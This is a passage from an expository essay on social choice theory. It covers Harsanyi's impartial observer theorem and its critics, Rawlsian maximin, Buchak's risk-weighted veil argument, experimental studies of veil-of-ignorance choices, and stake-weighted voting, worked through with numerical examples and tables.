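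Pattanaik suggested accepting that observers disagree and combining their moral rankings with Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. In the example, we would add the banker's and the shoemaker's averages, perhaps with weights. Mongin finds this unconvincing because the theorem relies on unanimity, and it is doubtful that society should defer to unanimous moral judgements as it does to unanimous personal preferences. The proposal also brings back the original problem, since we would have to decide how much each observer's moral view counts.

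### Equal chance as an ethical premise

Even if all observers agreed, we would still need a reason for assigning equal chances. Harsanyi moved from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and then from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second step relies on a principle, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, that you should treat possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to think one more likely than another. This principle is controversial, and many theories of rational belief do not require it.

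One could instead defend equal chances on ethical grounds, but Mongin objects that this "begs the equal weights in the sum". The derivation shows why. If we replace the chance 1/n of being person j with some other probability pⱼ, every other step still works, and the conclusion becomes

w(x) = p₁u₁(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x).

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk nevertheless find the equal-chance principle plausible as an expression of impartiality. On this view, the observer assigns equal probabilities to express the idea that nobody's identity matters more than anybody else's, not to estimate anything. This idea is what many people mean by impartiality.

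This is the best defence of the assumption, and with it the argument still has some use. Equal treatment alone is compatible with maximin, leximin and many other rules. Someone who already believes in equal treatment can learn from Harsanyi that, combined with the vNM axioms and acceptance, it leads to averaging utilities. But the equal-chance premise, like anonymity, will not persuade someone who thinks people deserve different weights.

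If equal chances only express equal treatment, we also do not need the lottery. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's migraine principle from the previous section expresses the same idea, since it implies that it makes no difference whether Ann or Bob is ill. Their principle makes it easier to see that equal treatment is a moral assumption.

Giving an observer an equal chance of being anyone also leaves open who counts as "anyone", which matters when policies change the number of people who exist. When the population is fixed, maximising the average is the same as maximising the total. But suppose one policy leads to two people with a utility of 8 each, and another leads to four people with a utility of 5 each. An observer who is certain to exist prefers the first policy, because 8 is more than 5. Hammond includes everyone who might exist and gives non-existence a utility of 0. If there are four possible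 people, the first policy then has an expected utility of (8 + 8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4 and the second has 5, so the observer prefers the second.

### Accidents of birth and life chances

Harsanyi's observer treats all risks alike. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) distinguish the imaginary lottery over who the observer will be, whose results they call *accidents of birth*, from the real lotteries people face during their lives, which they call *life chances*.

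The distinction matters in cases like Diamond's example of the twins. Suppose a hospital can treat either Ann or Bob, and the observer assigns a utility of 1 to being either person with the treatment and 0 to being either without it. The observer has a 50 per cent chance of getting the treatment whether the hospital gives it to Ann or tosses a coin. Harsanyi's formula therefore gives both policies 0.5, even if the coin toss seems fairer.

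Grant and colleagues keep the acceptance assumption but apply the independence axiom more narrowly. Each individual satisfies it for lotteries over outcomes, and the observer satisfies it for lotteries over identities. They also assume that no outcome lottery is better for one person without being worse for someone else. The observer's preferences then have the form

V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

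where zⱼ is the chance of being person j, Uⱼ is person j's expected utility from the real lottery, and φⱼ is some increasing function. This is *generalised utilitarianism*. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which these functions are straight lines.

If φ is the square root for both Ann and Bob, giving Ann the treatment has a value of ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so its value is ½√0.5 + ½√0.5, or about 0.71. The observer now prefers the coin toss. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer never prefers accidents of birth to equivalent life chances exactly when, for each person's φ, each further unit of expected utility adds no more than the one before. An observer who is always indifferent between the two must follow Harsanyi's formula.

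Equal chances therefore do not guarantee that everyone's expected utility has the same weight. If the observer takes the square root of each person's expected utility, a small increase in expected utility counts twice as much for someone at 0.25 as for someone at 1, even if the observer is equally likely to be either person.

The curve can also bend the other way if everyone hates living with risk but the observer hardly minds the imaginary lottery over identities. The observer might then prefer a society in which people know their fates from birth. Such an observer would rather give the treatment to Ann outright than make both of them wait for a coin toss.

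### Whose attitude to risk?

Grant and colleagues' other objection concerns who bears a risk. Suppose now that doctors can divide the treatment, and the observer thinks that Ann and Bob are equally well off whenever they have equal shares. Ann is indifferent between half of the treatment and a coin toss for all or none of it. Bob is more cautious and is indifferent between a third of the treatment and the same coin toss. By acceptance, facing the coin toss as Ann is as good as being Ann with half, and facing it as Bob is as good as being Bob with a third. The observer should therefore prefer to face it as Ann.

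Harsanyi's observer can't hold all of these views. If having all of the treatment is worth 1 as either person and having none is worth 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 as either person. Being Ann with half of the treatment is then as good as being Bob with a third. The observer must conclude that Bob is better off than Ann when they have equal shares, just because Bob is more cautious. Generalised utilitarianism avoids this by using different functions φ for Ann and Bob.

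It creates another way for observers to disagree. Even if they all knew exactly how well off each person would be under every policy, they could have different attitudes to the risk of being one person rather than another. Grant and colleagues note that such observers would make different social choices.

### Harsanyi's lottery of birth

In *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), Harsanyi replied to the concern about fairness. As Grant and colleagues report, he doubted that random selection makes a policy any fairer. Even if it does, he argued, a coin toss is unnecessary because the "great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being each person. Bob might have been Ann, so giving the treatment to Ann does not deprive him of a fair chance.

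This reply seems unlikely to satisfy Bob, because no lottery took place before he was born, and the chance of having been someone else does him no good now. It also has the implausible implication that reserving the best jobs for eldest children is as fair as drawing lots for them, so long as total utility is the same, because everyone could have been an eldest child.

But an observer who cares only about their own prospects has no reason to prefer the coin toss, because they have a 50 per cent chance of the treatment either way. If they do prefer it, they probably already believe that real chances matter morally. Generalised utilitarianism is compatible with this belief, but not knowing who you will be does not justify it. *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Borah, 2019) instead assumes that individuals themselves care about fair procedures. An observer who imagines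 being Bob would then also adopt Bob's view about whether the hospital should toss a coin.

The objection about attitudes to risk does not depend on any view about fairness. Harsanyi could answer it by insisting that Bob with a third of the treatment is as well off as Ann with half, but that answer assumes that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures well-being, which Sen disputed.

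## What if the chances of being each person are unequal or unknown?

Harsanyi's observer has the same chance, 1/n, of being each of n people. But someone who knew nothing about who they were would not know these chances either. Mongin therefore keeps most of Harsanyi's argument but lets observers use their own estimates of the chances. Rawls thought people choosing a just society should not use probabilities at all, and others have looked for a position between these two.

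### Weights as the observer's own probabilities

Suppes's weights of 2, 1/3 and 1/3 could reflect an observer's chances of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of being persons 1, 2 and 3. They could also reflect an equal chance of being each person, combined with a belief that person 1 benefits more from each gain. The observer's choices between social outcomes do not show which explanation is correct.

Mongin's *subjective-probability theorem* separates them by giving the observer two sets of preferences, one over lotteries with stated chances of being each person and another over social states in which the observer isn't told the chances. The method comes from a 1963 paper by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who used gambles with known odds to measure people's beliefs about events with unknown odds.

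Suppose that an observer with an equal stated chance of being anyone is indifferent between giving an extra unit of welfare to person 1 and giving it to person 2. When the chances are not stated, however, the observer is indifferent between giving person 2 a unit for certain and giving person 1 a one-in-six chance of a unit. The first comparison shows that the observer considers the two gains equally large, so the second must reflect a belief about who they will be. The observer thinks being person 1 is six times as likely as being person 2, as it would be if the chances were 3/4 and 1/8.

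The theorem has four main assumptions:

- Both sets of preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The observer's moral ranking of social states is the same as their preference when the chances are not stated.
- If two social states differ only in what one person gets, the observer prefers the one that this person prefers.
- When the observer considers only what it would be like to be one particular person, the two sets of preferences agree.

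It follows that observer i ranks social states by

wᵢ = pᵢ(1)Uᵢ₁ + … + pᵢ(n)Uᵢₙ,

where pᵢ(j) is the observer's probability of being person j, and Uᵢⱼ is person j's expected utility on the observer's scale. The probabilities are unique. In Harsanyi's version, we could double Ann's utility numbers and halve her weight without changing anything. Here that would conflict with the observer's choices when the chances are stated, so the weights have a definite meaning.

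The chances are usually unequal, because standard theories of rational belief do not say which probabilities an observer should start with. Observers such as the banker and the shoemaker could agree about how good each life would be but assign different probabilities to being each person, and so rank social states differently. According to Mongin, Pattanaik's proposal to combine the observers' rankings using Harsanyi's aggregation theorem therefore fails, because the theorem does not extend to people who assign different probabilities.

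### Is a lopsided observer impartial?

An observer who assumes a 3/4 chance of being person 1 does not know who they are, so they are impartial in the sense that Mongin starts from. But if the 3/4 is based on evidence, the observer is not completely ignorant, and the thought experiment was meant to exclude judges who can guess their own position. If it is not based on evidence, the observer gives person 1's interests extra weight because of a hunch.

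The theorem also allows much more extreme hunches. An observer could assign a probability of 0.98 to being person 1 and 0.01 to being each of the others. This observer would take 97 units of welfare from person 2 to give person 1 one unit.

Mongin accepts that readers may find unequal weights unpalatable, but replies that "at least, we do have an argument now". The argument does explain how ignorance and rational choice can produce a definite set of weights. But it gives person 2 no reason to accept them. It would be strange to tell people that their interests count for less because an imaginary judge thought it unlikely that he or she would turn out to be them. (This is different from saying that a decision is unlikely to affect them.)

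Mongin also sketches a version in which the observer knows how common the causes of different tastes are and uses these objective frequencies as the probabilities. This would make the weights less arbitrary, but it could give a person with common tastes more weight than a person with rare ones, which does not seem fairer.

People can also be uncertain about what a policy will do. In *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty*, Berens and Chochua assume that the observer knows the chance of being each person, but that people may disagree about how likely various outcomes are. An observer who imagines being someone takes on that person's beliefs as well as their tastes. The observer then values a policy by multiplying each person's own evaluation of it by the chance of being that person and adding the results.

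The main example is a decision that four US Navy SEALs faced in Afghanistan in 2005. Goatherds had come across their hiding place, and the team had to choose between killing them and letting them go. The SEALs let them go, the goatherds told the Taliban, and three of the four SEALs died. People could agree about which outcomes would be worst but disagree about how likely the goatherds were to tell the Taliban.

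An observer who adopts someone's beliefs respects that person's point of view but also adopts their mistakes. If Bob wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous, an observer who shares his belief will count the vaccine as bad for him. It seems better to ask how the vaccine would actually affect Bob, including any distress his belief causes.

### Rawls's argument for maximin

Rawls's choosers do not use probabilities. They choose principles for a society's basic institutions, which distribute what he called *primary goods*: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, his *difference principle* allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

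His argument for this principle treats maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls did not recommend maximin for every decision. He thought that it makes sense when three conditions hold:

- The choosers have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible results that they could hardly accept.

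Suppose that one society allows slavery and another gives everyone a decent life. Someone who did not know what position they would have in either would have a strong reason to choose the second, even if the slave owners in the first were extremely well off.

The second and third conditions are plausible for income, since someone with a decent income may care little about becoming rich. They are less plausible for welfare. If the numbers in (1, 9) and (4, 4) measure welfare, the gain from 4 to 9 is larger than the loss from 4 to 1. If someone hardly cares about moving from 4 to 9, then 9 is the wrong number for their welfare. Rawls's argument therefore supports special concern for people with the fewest primary goods more clearly than it supports giving all the weight to the lowest level of welfare.

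The first condition is not enough, because there are other ways to choose without probabilities. Gajdos and Kandil (2008) point out in *The ignorant observer* that an observer as cautious as maximin requires must consider being the worst-off person *for certain* at least as good as not knowing who they will be. Given (1, 9), such an observer would willingly take the first person's place, although not knowing leaves some possibility of a 9 and can't lead to anything worse than a 1. It is hard to see how ignorance alone could justify this.

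Rawls was less committed to maximin than this argument may suggest. Gajdos and Kandil quote a 1974 article in which he wrote that he did "not wish to overemphasize this criterion" and that further investigation might favour another conception of justice.

### Ignorance as the set of all probabilities

Gajdos and Kandil represent complete ignorance by the set of *all* possible probability distributions over identities. In a choice involving two people, the chance of being person 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. If we call it p, the observer's expected welfare in (1, 9) is

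p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 8p.

This could be anywhere from 1 to 9. In (4, 4), expected welfare is 4 whatever the value of p.

A completely pessimistic observer considers the whole set and judges each option by its worst case, which gives maximin. Other observers consider only part of the set. Under Gajdos and Kandil's strictest conditions, this smaller set is centred on equal chances, and the value of an outcome is

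θ × (lowest welfare) + (1 − θ) × (average welfare),

where θ (theta) is a number from 0 to 1. Harsanyi's rule has θ = 0 and maximin has θ = 1.

For (1, 9), the lowest welfare is 1 and the average is 5, so its value is θ + 5(1 − θ) = 5 − 4θ. The value of (4, 4) is always 4. The observer therefore prefers (1, 9) if θ is below 1/4, prefers (4, 4) if θ is above 1/4, and is indifferent if θ is 1/4. When θ = 1/4, the observer considers values of p between 3/8 and 5/8. The worst of these for (1, 9) is 5/8, which gives an expected welfare of 9 − 5 = 4.

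This account treats people more equally than Mongin's does. The set of all probability distributions does not favour anyone, and an anonymity condition prevents the observer from favouring anyone when narrowing it down. But the condition is an extra assumption. Without it, the observer could narrow the set to chances of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which would bring back Suppes's unequal weights.

Gajdos and Kandil also need to compare people's welfare. They assume that everyone's utility has the same range from worst to best, which lets them rescale utilities as relative utilitarianism does. One objection is that a disabled person may be unable to reach the same level of well-being as someone else. They reply that the possible social states should include one in which that person is not disabled. This makes the assumption easier to defend, but "worst off" then depends on where people stand within their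 range of possibilities, including some that may never be available to them.

In Diamond's example of the twins, giving the benefit to the first twin has a value of (1 − θ)/2, while tossing a coin for it has a value of 1/2, so the observer prefers the fairer coin toss whenever θ is above 0. But if there is also a third person who gets nothing, both options have a value of (1 − θ)/3, and the observer no longer cares whether the twins get a fair chance. Gajdos and Kandil acknowledge this limitation but still consider a value of θ strictly between 0 and 1 reasonable.

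Their theorem does not determine which value to choose. They conclude that impartiality cannot settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls, because both rules are compatible with it. The rules differ in how much they assume the observer dislikes uncertainty.

The compromise unexpectedly helps us find out how a society compares its members' welfare. Suppose Ann is worse off than Bob, and θ is 1/2. With two people, the worse-off one has a weight of 3/4 and the better-off one has a weight of 1/4, so a small gain for Ann counts three times as much as one for Bob. If Ann's welfare rises past Bob's, their weights switch, and a small gain for her counts only a third as much as one for him. The society considers them equally well off at the point where the weights switch. Two such points fix a common scale for their utilities.

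In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen proves a general version of this result for rules that are uncertain about the weights and judge each option by the least favourable weights. Mononen calls plain utilitarianism a "knife-edge case", because the weights never switch and so the units remain hidden. The result shows how to infer a society's interpersonal comparisons from its choices, but those comparisons may still be wrong.

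### Buchak's argument from caution

Like Harsanyi, *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) assumes that people know how well off everyone will be and have an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak treats equal chances as a way of expressing equal treatment and does not claim that ignorance justifies them. Unlike Harsanyi, Buchak allows people to give more weight to the worse possibilities than expected-utility theory permits.

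Buchak gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a dull job for a risky start-up. The job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the job's.

We can calculate this in another way. The person gets at least 1 for certain, has an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of a further 2, and a 1 per cent chance of 1 more after that:

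1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

In Buchak's theory, a *risk function* r replaces each probability p in this sum with r(p). A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so an 80 per cent chance of an improvement has a weight of 0.64. The start-up is then worth about 3.1, and the person keeps the job. This person knows the probabilities but gives less importance to benefits that are not guaranteed.

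In (1, 9), the observer gets at least 1 and has an even chance of 8 more. With r(p) = p², the value is

1 + (1/2)² × 8 = 3.

Since (4, 4) is worth 4, it ranks higher. We can also write the value of (1, 9) as 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 9. The worse-off place has a weight of 3/4 and the better-off place 1/4, whoever occupies them, so (9, 1) is also worth 3. With three people, the weights from worst off to best off are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. These are rank weights, so they satisfy anonymity and always agree with Suppes's criterion.

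People count equally only because the observer has an equal chance of being each of them. Caution alone does not ensure this. If the same observer had a 3/4 chance of being person 1, (1, 9) would be worth 1 + (1/4)² × 8 = 1.5, while (9, 1) would be worth 1 + (3/4)² × 8 = 5.5.

The table compares the rules for two people with equal chances. In every row, (4, 4) is worth 4.

| Observer | Weight on the worse-off place | Value of (1, 9) | Choice |
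|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p | 0.29 | 6.7 | (1, 9) |
| Harsanyi's | 0.5 | 5 | (1, 9) |
| Gajdos and Kandil's, θ = 1/4 | 0.625 | 4 | tie |
| Buchak's, r(p) = p² | 0.75 | 3 | (4, 4) |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | (4, 4) |

Buchak thinks rational people can have a wide range of risk functions, including risk-seeking ones, so she needs to explain why a cautious one should determine what is just. She argues that we should be careful when taking risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and you can't tell whether the cause is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful. Ice would help a pulled muscle slightly and do nothing for a spasm. You might try heat on your own shoulder, but if you don't know your acquaintance's attitude to risk, it seems you should use ice.

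Buchak concludes from such cases that we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless we know that the person feels differently. This excludes maximin, since never leaving the house for fear of a car accident is unreasonable. Behind the veil, the same principle leads to what Buchak calls *relative prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to the relatively worse off but some weight to everyone.

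The example is persuasive about shoulders, but it does not determine which risk function to use. The observer ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9) only if they give an even chance of an improvement a weight below 3/8, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the most cautious reasonable attitude gives it so little weight. The cases also differ, because your acquaintance may complain if you take a risk they would have refused, whereas nobody actually faces the risk in an imaginary lottery over identities. There, the person in the worst position complains about how little they have.

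### Objections to Buchak's argument

Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that, when policies have uncertain effects, this use of the veil can support a policy that every rational individual opposes, or one that is guaranteed to produce a worse distribution.

We can see how the second problem arises with r(p) = p². The results of two policies depend on a coin toss:

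| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9) | (9, 9) |
| B | (4, 4) | (9.5, 9.5) |

By Buchak's weights, B leads to the better distribution however the coin lands, since 4 is more than 3 and 9.5 is more than 9. But an observer who does not know who they are or how the coin will land faces a single lottery under each option. Under A, they have a 3/4 chance of 9 and a 1/4 chance of 1, which is worth 1 + (3/4)² × 8 = 5.5. Under B, they have an even chance of 4 or 9.5, which is worth 4 + (1/2)² × 5.5 = 5.375, so they choose A.

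Buchak's 2017 argument covers only cases in which people know what each position will contain, so it does not directly recommend A. But nearly all real policies have uncertain effects. Someone who wants to keep Buchak's weights could apply them to each possible distribution first and then account for the coin, but they would no longer be treating the choice as one a person would make for themselves behind the veil.

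Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges the equal-chance assumption instead. Weithman considers whether Buchak's argument can answer Rawls's question about how basic institutions should distribute primary goods. If a chooser has an equal chance of being each person, their chance of being in a given social class is proportional to its size. Choosers therefore need to know how large each class would be under every principle they consider.

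Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. For instance, the classes in a society that maximised average utility would depend on which jobs it needed to fill, what wages people would demand, and how much they would enjoy work compared with leisure. Even perfect labour markets might settle at different points in different societies.

According to Weithman, Buchak has since asked what would follow if we *could* know the sizes of the classes, perhaps because a law of human behaviour meant that 60 per cent of people always ended up in the upper class. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, so Buchak sees no reason to exclude it.

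Weithman replies that the veil has purposes besides impartiality. Rawls also wanted the principles to apply to people as free and equal moral persons, and not to depend on the society they live in. Suppose the choosers prefer one principle because of the class sizes their society's culture and labour market would produce. If that culture or labour market is unjust, a principle chosen by taking it for granted is poorly suited to criticising it.

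This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the choosers to select a principle by predicting its effects in a single society, but it is less of a problem for the weights themselves. We can ask the choosers to rank (1, 9), (4, 4) and every other possible distribution without telling them which of these their society can achieve. Weithman also allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources, where we need information about a particular society anyway.

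### Aversion to unknown chances

Buchak's observer dislikes risk but knows the chances exactly. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) considers observers who also dislike not knowing the chances (*ambiguity aversion*).

Imagine two coins. You know that the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you think both possibilities are equally likely. For either coin, you should be 50 per cent confident of heads. Yet many people would pay more for a bet that wins $10 if the first coin lands heads than for the same bet on the second.

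We can represent this preference by giving value to chances themselves. Suppose a chance of winning is worth its square root. A bet on the fair coin is then worth √0.5, or about 0.71. The other coin gives you either a certain win, worth 1, or no chance of winning, worth 0, so a bet on it is worth 0.5 on average. Stefánsson argues that preferring the fair coin is a form of risk aversion, because the average chance of winning is the same for both coins but the other coin's possible chances are more spread out. If Buchak is right that we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude, and ambiguity aversion is reasonable, then the observer should be averse to ambiguity too.

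The chance of being in a group corresponds to the proportion of people in it. If the observer cares about the chances themselves, the value of being in a group can depend on how many people are in each of the other groups. Stefánsson illustrates this with two groups of equal size whose welfare, considered separately, is 9 and 4. When both groups exist together, the moral value of a person's being in the first might be 3 and in the second 2, so the distribution has a value of 2.5. If everybody were in the first group, the value of being in it would be more than 3.

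Stefánsson calls the resulting view *distribution-sensitive utilitarianism*, but it is a form of egalitarianism, because on this view equality can matter even if it does not affect anyone's welfare. Under Stefánsson's assumptions, an observer who is sensitive to ambiguity can't be an ordinary utilitarian or prioritarian. On those views, a person's chances no longer matter once we know how things turned out for them. Many people reject this when they say that a patient who died waiting for a kidney should at least have had a fair chance of getting one.

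The argument implies that the distribution can affect how much each person's welfare contributes, but it does not specify by how much, so it cannot be used to rank (1, 9) against (4, 4) without further assumptions. Stefánsson also points out that utilitarians and prioritarians who are confident in their view and think that ambiguity aversion is rational may instead conclude that choices behind a veil of ignorance are a poor guide to justice.

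### What do people choose in experiments?

In experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups, mostly of five students, to agree on a rule for distributing income. Each member was then randomly assigned to an income class, which determined how much money they received. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

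The experiments took place in the United States, Canada and Poland. Of about 80 groups, roughly 78 per cent chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum. About 12 per cent chose to maximise the average alone, 9 per cent chose the limit on the gap, and only about 1 per cent chose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls's principle requires.

The popular choice looks like a compromise between Harsanyi and Rawls, but it differs from the ones in Gajdos and Kandil and in Buchak. Suppose a group sets the minimum at 2. It will prefer (4, 4) to (1, 1000) because (1, 1000) leaves someone below the minimum. It will also prefer (2, 100) to (3, 3) because both meet the minimum and (2, 100) has the higher average. No fixed rank weights can produce both preferences. The first requires the worse-off position to have more than 332 times the weight of the better-off one, and the second requires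 less than 97 times.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, asked people about moral dilemmas instead of income. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, some first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They were more likely than the others to favour the greater number, for example by sacrificing one person to save several or by giving to a charity that helps more people.

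In a later study, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021), Huang and colleagues asked participants whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a younger or an older patient. Imagining that they did not know their own age made participants more willing to save the younger patient. The effect was especially large among older participants, who otherwise tended to oppose this. The first experiment had 414 participants, and a replication with 1,276 had the same result.

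These results do little to support Harsanyi against Rawls, because the dilemmas do not really test the difference between them. Suppose we can save either five people or one, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. From worst off to best off, saving five gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and saving one gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The first is better by Suppes's criterion, so it scores higher under every set of positive rank weights. Maximin ranks the two equally, because somebody dies either way. In the ventilator case, saving the younger patient probably adds more years of life, and it also helps the person who would otherwise have the shortest life. The experiments suggest that the veil makes people more impartial, but they reveal little about how much extra weight people would give to the worst off.

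In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) gave participants a choice closer to that between (1, 9) and (4, 4). Participants played a game in which group members harvested trees, and some had fields with many more trees than others. They had to choose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which could either maximise the total harvest, mainly by helping players with the best fields, or give priority to those with the worst fields.

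Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people who did not know which position they would have were more likely to prioritise the worst off than people who did know. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, and they mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference in choices.

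These results differ from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's partly because the participants had different options. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could protect the poorest with a guaranteed minimum and still pursue a high average, but the people choosing a principle for the AI assistant could not. Some of those who gave priority to the worst off might have chosen a guaranteed minimum if it had been available. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups also had to agree unanimously, which may favour compromises.

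Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, compared how people divided money with someone else, before knowing which share they would get, with how they chose between similar gambles that affected only themselves. Both men and women responded to the risk, but the women also showed a concern for equality when another person was involved. If people bring such concerns behind the veil, their choices there do not show what a purely self-interested person would choose without knowing their position.

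## Should people who are more likely to be affected count for more?

The previous section discussed an imaginary observer's unequal chances of being each person. People also have unequal chances of being affected by a real decision, and it seems more natural to think that these chances should matter. When a town decides whether to build a flood barrier, for example, people who live by the river seem to have a stronger claim on the council's attention than people who live on a hill.

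Some people can have more at stake in building a flood barrier than others, either because a flood would harm them more or because they are more likely to have one. A person's *stake* in a decision is how much their welfare differs between the options, which is often uncertain. Suppose a flood would reduce Ann's or Bob's welfare by 10 units, and the barrier would prevent all floods. Without it, Ann's house has a 50 per cent chance of flooding and Bob's has a 10 per cent chance, so Ann's *expected stake* is 5 and Bob's is 1. Cara lives on a hill that floods don't reach, so she has no stake.

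### A sum of expected utilities already includes likelihood

Suppose that choosing x instead of y changes a person's utility by d with probability p, and otherwise makes no difference. The person's expected utility then differs between the options by

p × d + (1 − p) × 0 = p × d.

A plain sum of expected utilities therefore gives Ann's interest in the barrier five times as much influence as Bob's, even though both have the same personal weight. Cara drops out because her utility is the same either way. We don't need to decide in advance whose interests are relevant, since we could add everyone on Earth to both sides without changing the difference. (With rank weights this can fail, because a bystander's welfare can change which option ranks higher.)

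Giving Ann extra weight because her house is more likely to flood would count the probability twice, which can do harm. Suppose the town can protect only one house, and the two floods would now do different amounts of damage.

| | Chance of a flood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Expected loss × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |

The town should protect Bob's house, since this prevents the larger expected loss. If it multiplies each expected loss by the probability of a flood again, it will protect Ann's instead. If 100 towns faced the same choice, protecting all the houses like Bob's would prevent about 10 floods and save 300 units of welfare, while protecting all those like Ann's would prevent about 50 floods but save only 200 units.

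This mistake is easy to make when the numbers come from someone else. If a survey asks residents how bad a flood would be, we still have to multiply their answers by the probability of a flood, but if it asks how much the barrier is worth to them, they have probably taken that probability into account already.

### Why votes are different

A majority vote can lower total welfare because a ballot does not record how much is at stake for the voter. Suppose person 1 would be 10 units better off with x, while persons 2 and 3 would be 2 and 3 units better off with y, respectively. Then y wins by two votes to one, although total welfare is 5 units higher with x.

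If we weight each vote by the voter's stake, x wins by 10 to 5. When there are two options and people vote for whichever is better for them, this weighting always picks the option with higher total welfare. Let dᵢ be person i's welfare in x minus their welfare in y. Person i votes for x if dᵢ is positive and for y if it is negative, and their vote has weight |dᵢ|. The weighted votes for x then add up to the total gains from choosing x over y, and the weighted votes for y add up to the total losses. So x wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses, which is when x has the higher total welfare.

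In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a version of this for prioritarians too. If we take the square root of each person's welfare under each option and weight their vote by the difference, the option with the larger sum of square roots wins. A voter whose welfare would rise from 1 to 4 then has the same weight as one whose welfare would rise from 16 to 25.

Weighting by stakes also prevents the *Condorcet paradox*, a problem with three or more options. The table shows three voters' welfare under options A, B and C.

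| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 |

When each person has one vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so majority preferences form a cycle. When votes are weighted by stakes, A beats B by 10 to 3, B beats C by 4 to 3, and A beats C by 10 to 2. The resulting ranking of A, B, C matches the totals.

The weights have to change from one pair of options to the next. Voter 1 has a stake of 8 in the choice between A and B, but only 2 in the choice between B and C. If only voters 1 and 3 were choosing between B and C, C would be better, because voter 3 prefers C with a stake of 3, while voter 1 prefers B with a stake of 2. But if voter 1 kept a weight of 10 because whether A wins matters so much to them, B would win.

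### When stakes are uncertain

The people who organise a vote rarely know everyone's exact stake, but they can use expected stakes instead. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, prove this for representatives who vote on behalf of countries. Their rule weights each vote by the total gain a country's people can expect from the option their representative supports, given that the representative voted for it. The difference between the weighted totals is then the best available estimate of the difference in welfare.

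In a vote, then, people who are more likely to be affected should count for more. Ignoring what each would have to pay for the original barrier, Ann's vote on it should count five times as much as Bob's. This counts the probability only once, because a ballot does not show how likely the voter is to be affected.

The theorem assumes that preferences in different countries are independent. If one country's vote were evidence that people elsewhere also had a lot to gain, the right weight for that vote would depend on how everyone else had voted.

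Votes for and against a proposal can have different weights. Suppose each supporter of a new factory would gain 1 unit and each opponent would lose 2. The factory then raises total welfare only if more than two thirds of voters support it. More generally, if opponents' stakes are γ (gamma) times as large as supporters', the threshold is γ/(γ + 1). When opponents have more at stake, this is a reason to require more than a simple majority. Under the European Union's Nice Treaty of 2000, a proposal needed about 73.9 per cent of the weighted votes. Barberà and Jackson calculate that this would be the best threshold if countries cared roughly three times as much about avoiding changes they opposed as about getting changes they supported.

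A large population does not always mean a large expected stake. In one of their examples, two countries have one inhabitant each and the third has three. Everyone has a stake of 1, is equally likely to prefer either option, and forms an opinion independently. The representative of the large country follows its majority. A quarter of the time its people are unanimous, so the representative's side gains 3 units. Otherwise they split two to one, for a net gain of 1. The expected gain is

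1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5.

The two small countries have a combined weight of 2, so together they should outvote the large one, even though it has more people. But if the large country's three inhabitants always agreed, its weight would be 3 and it should decide alone.

### How badly can a vote go wrong?

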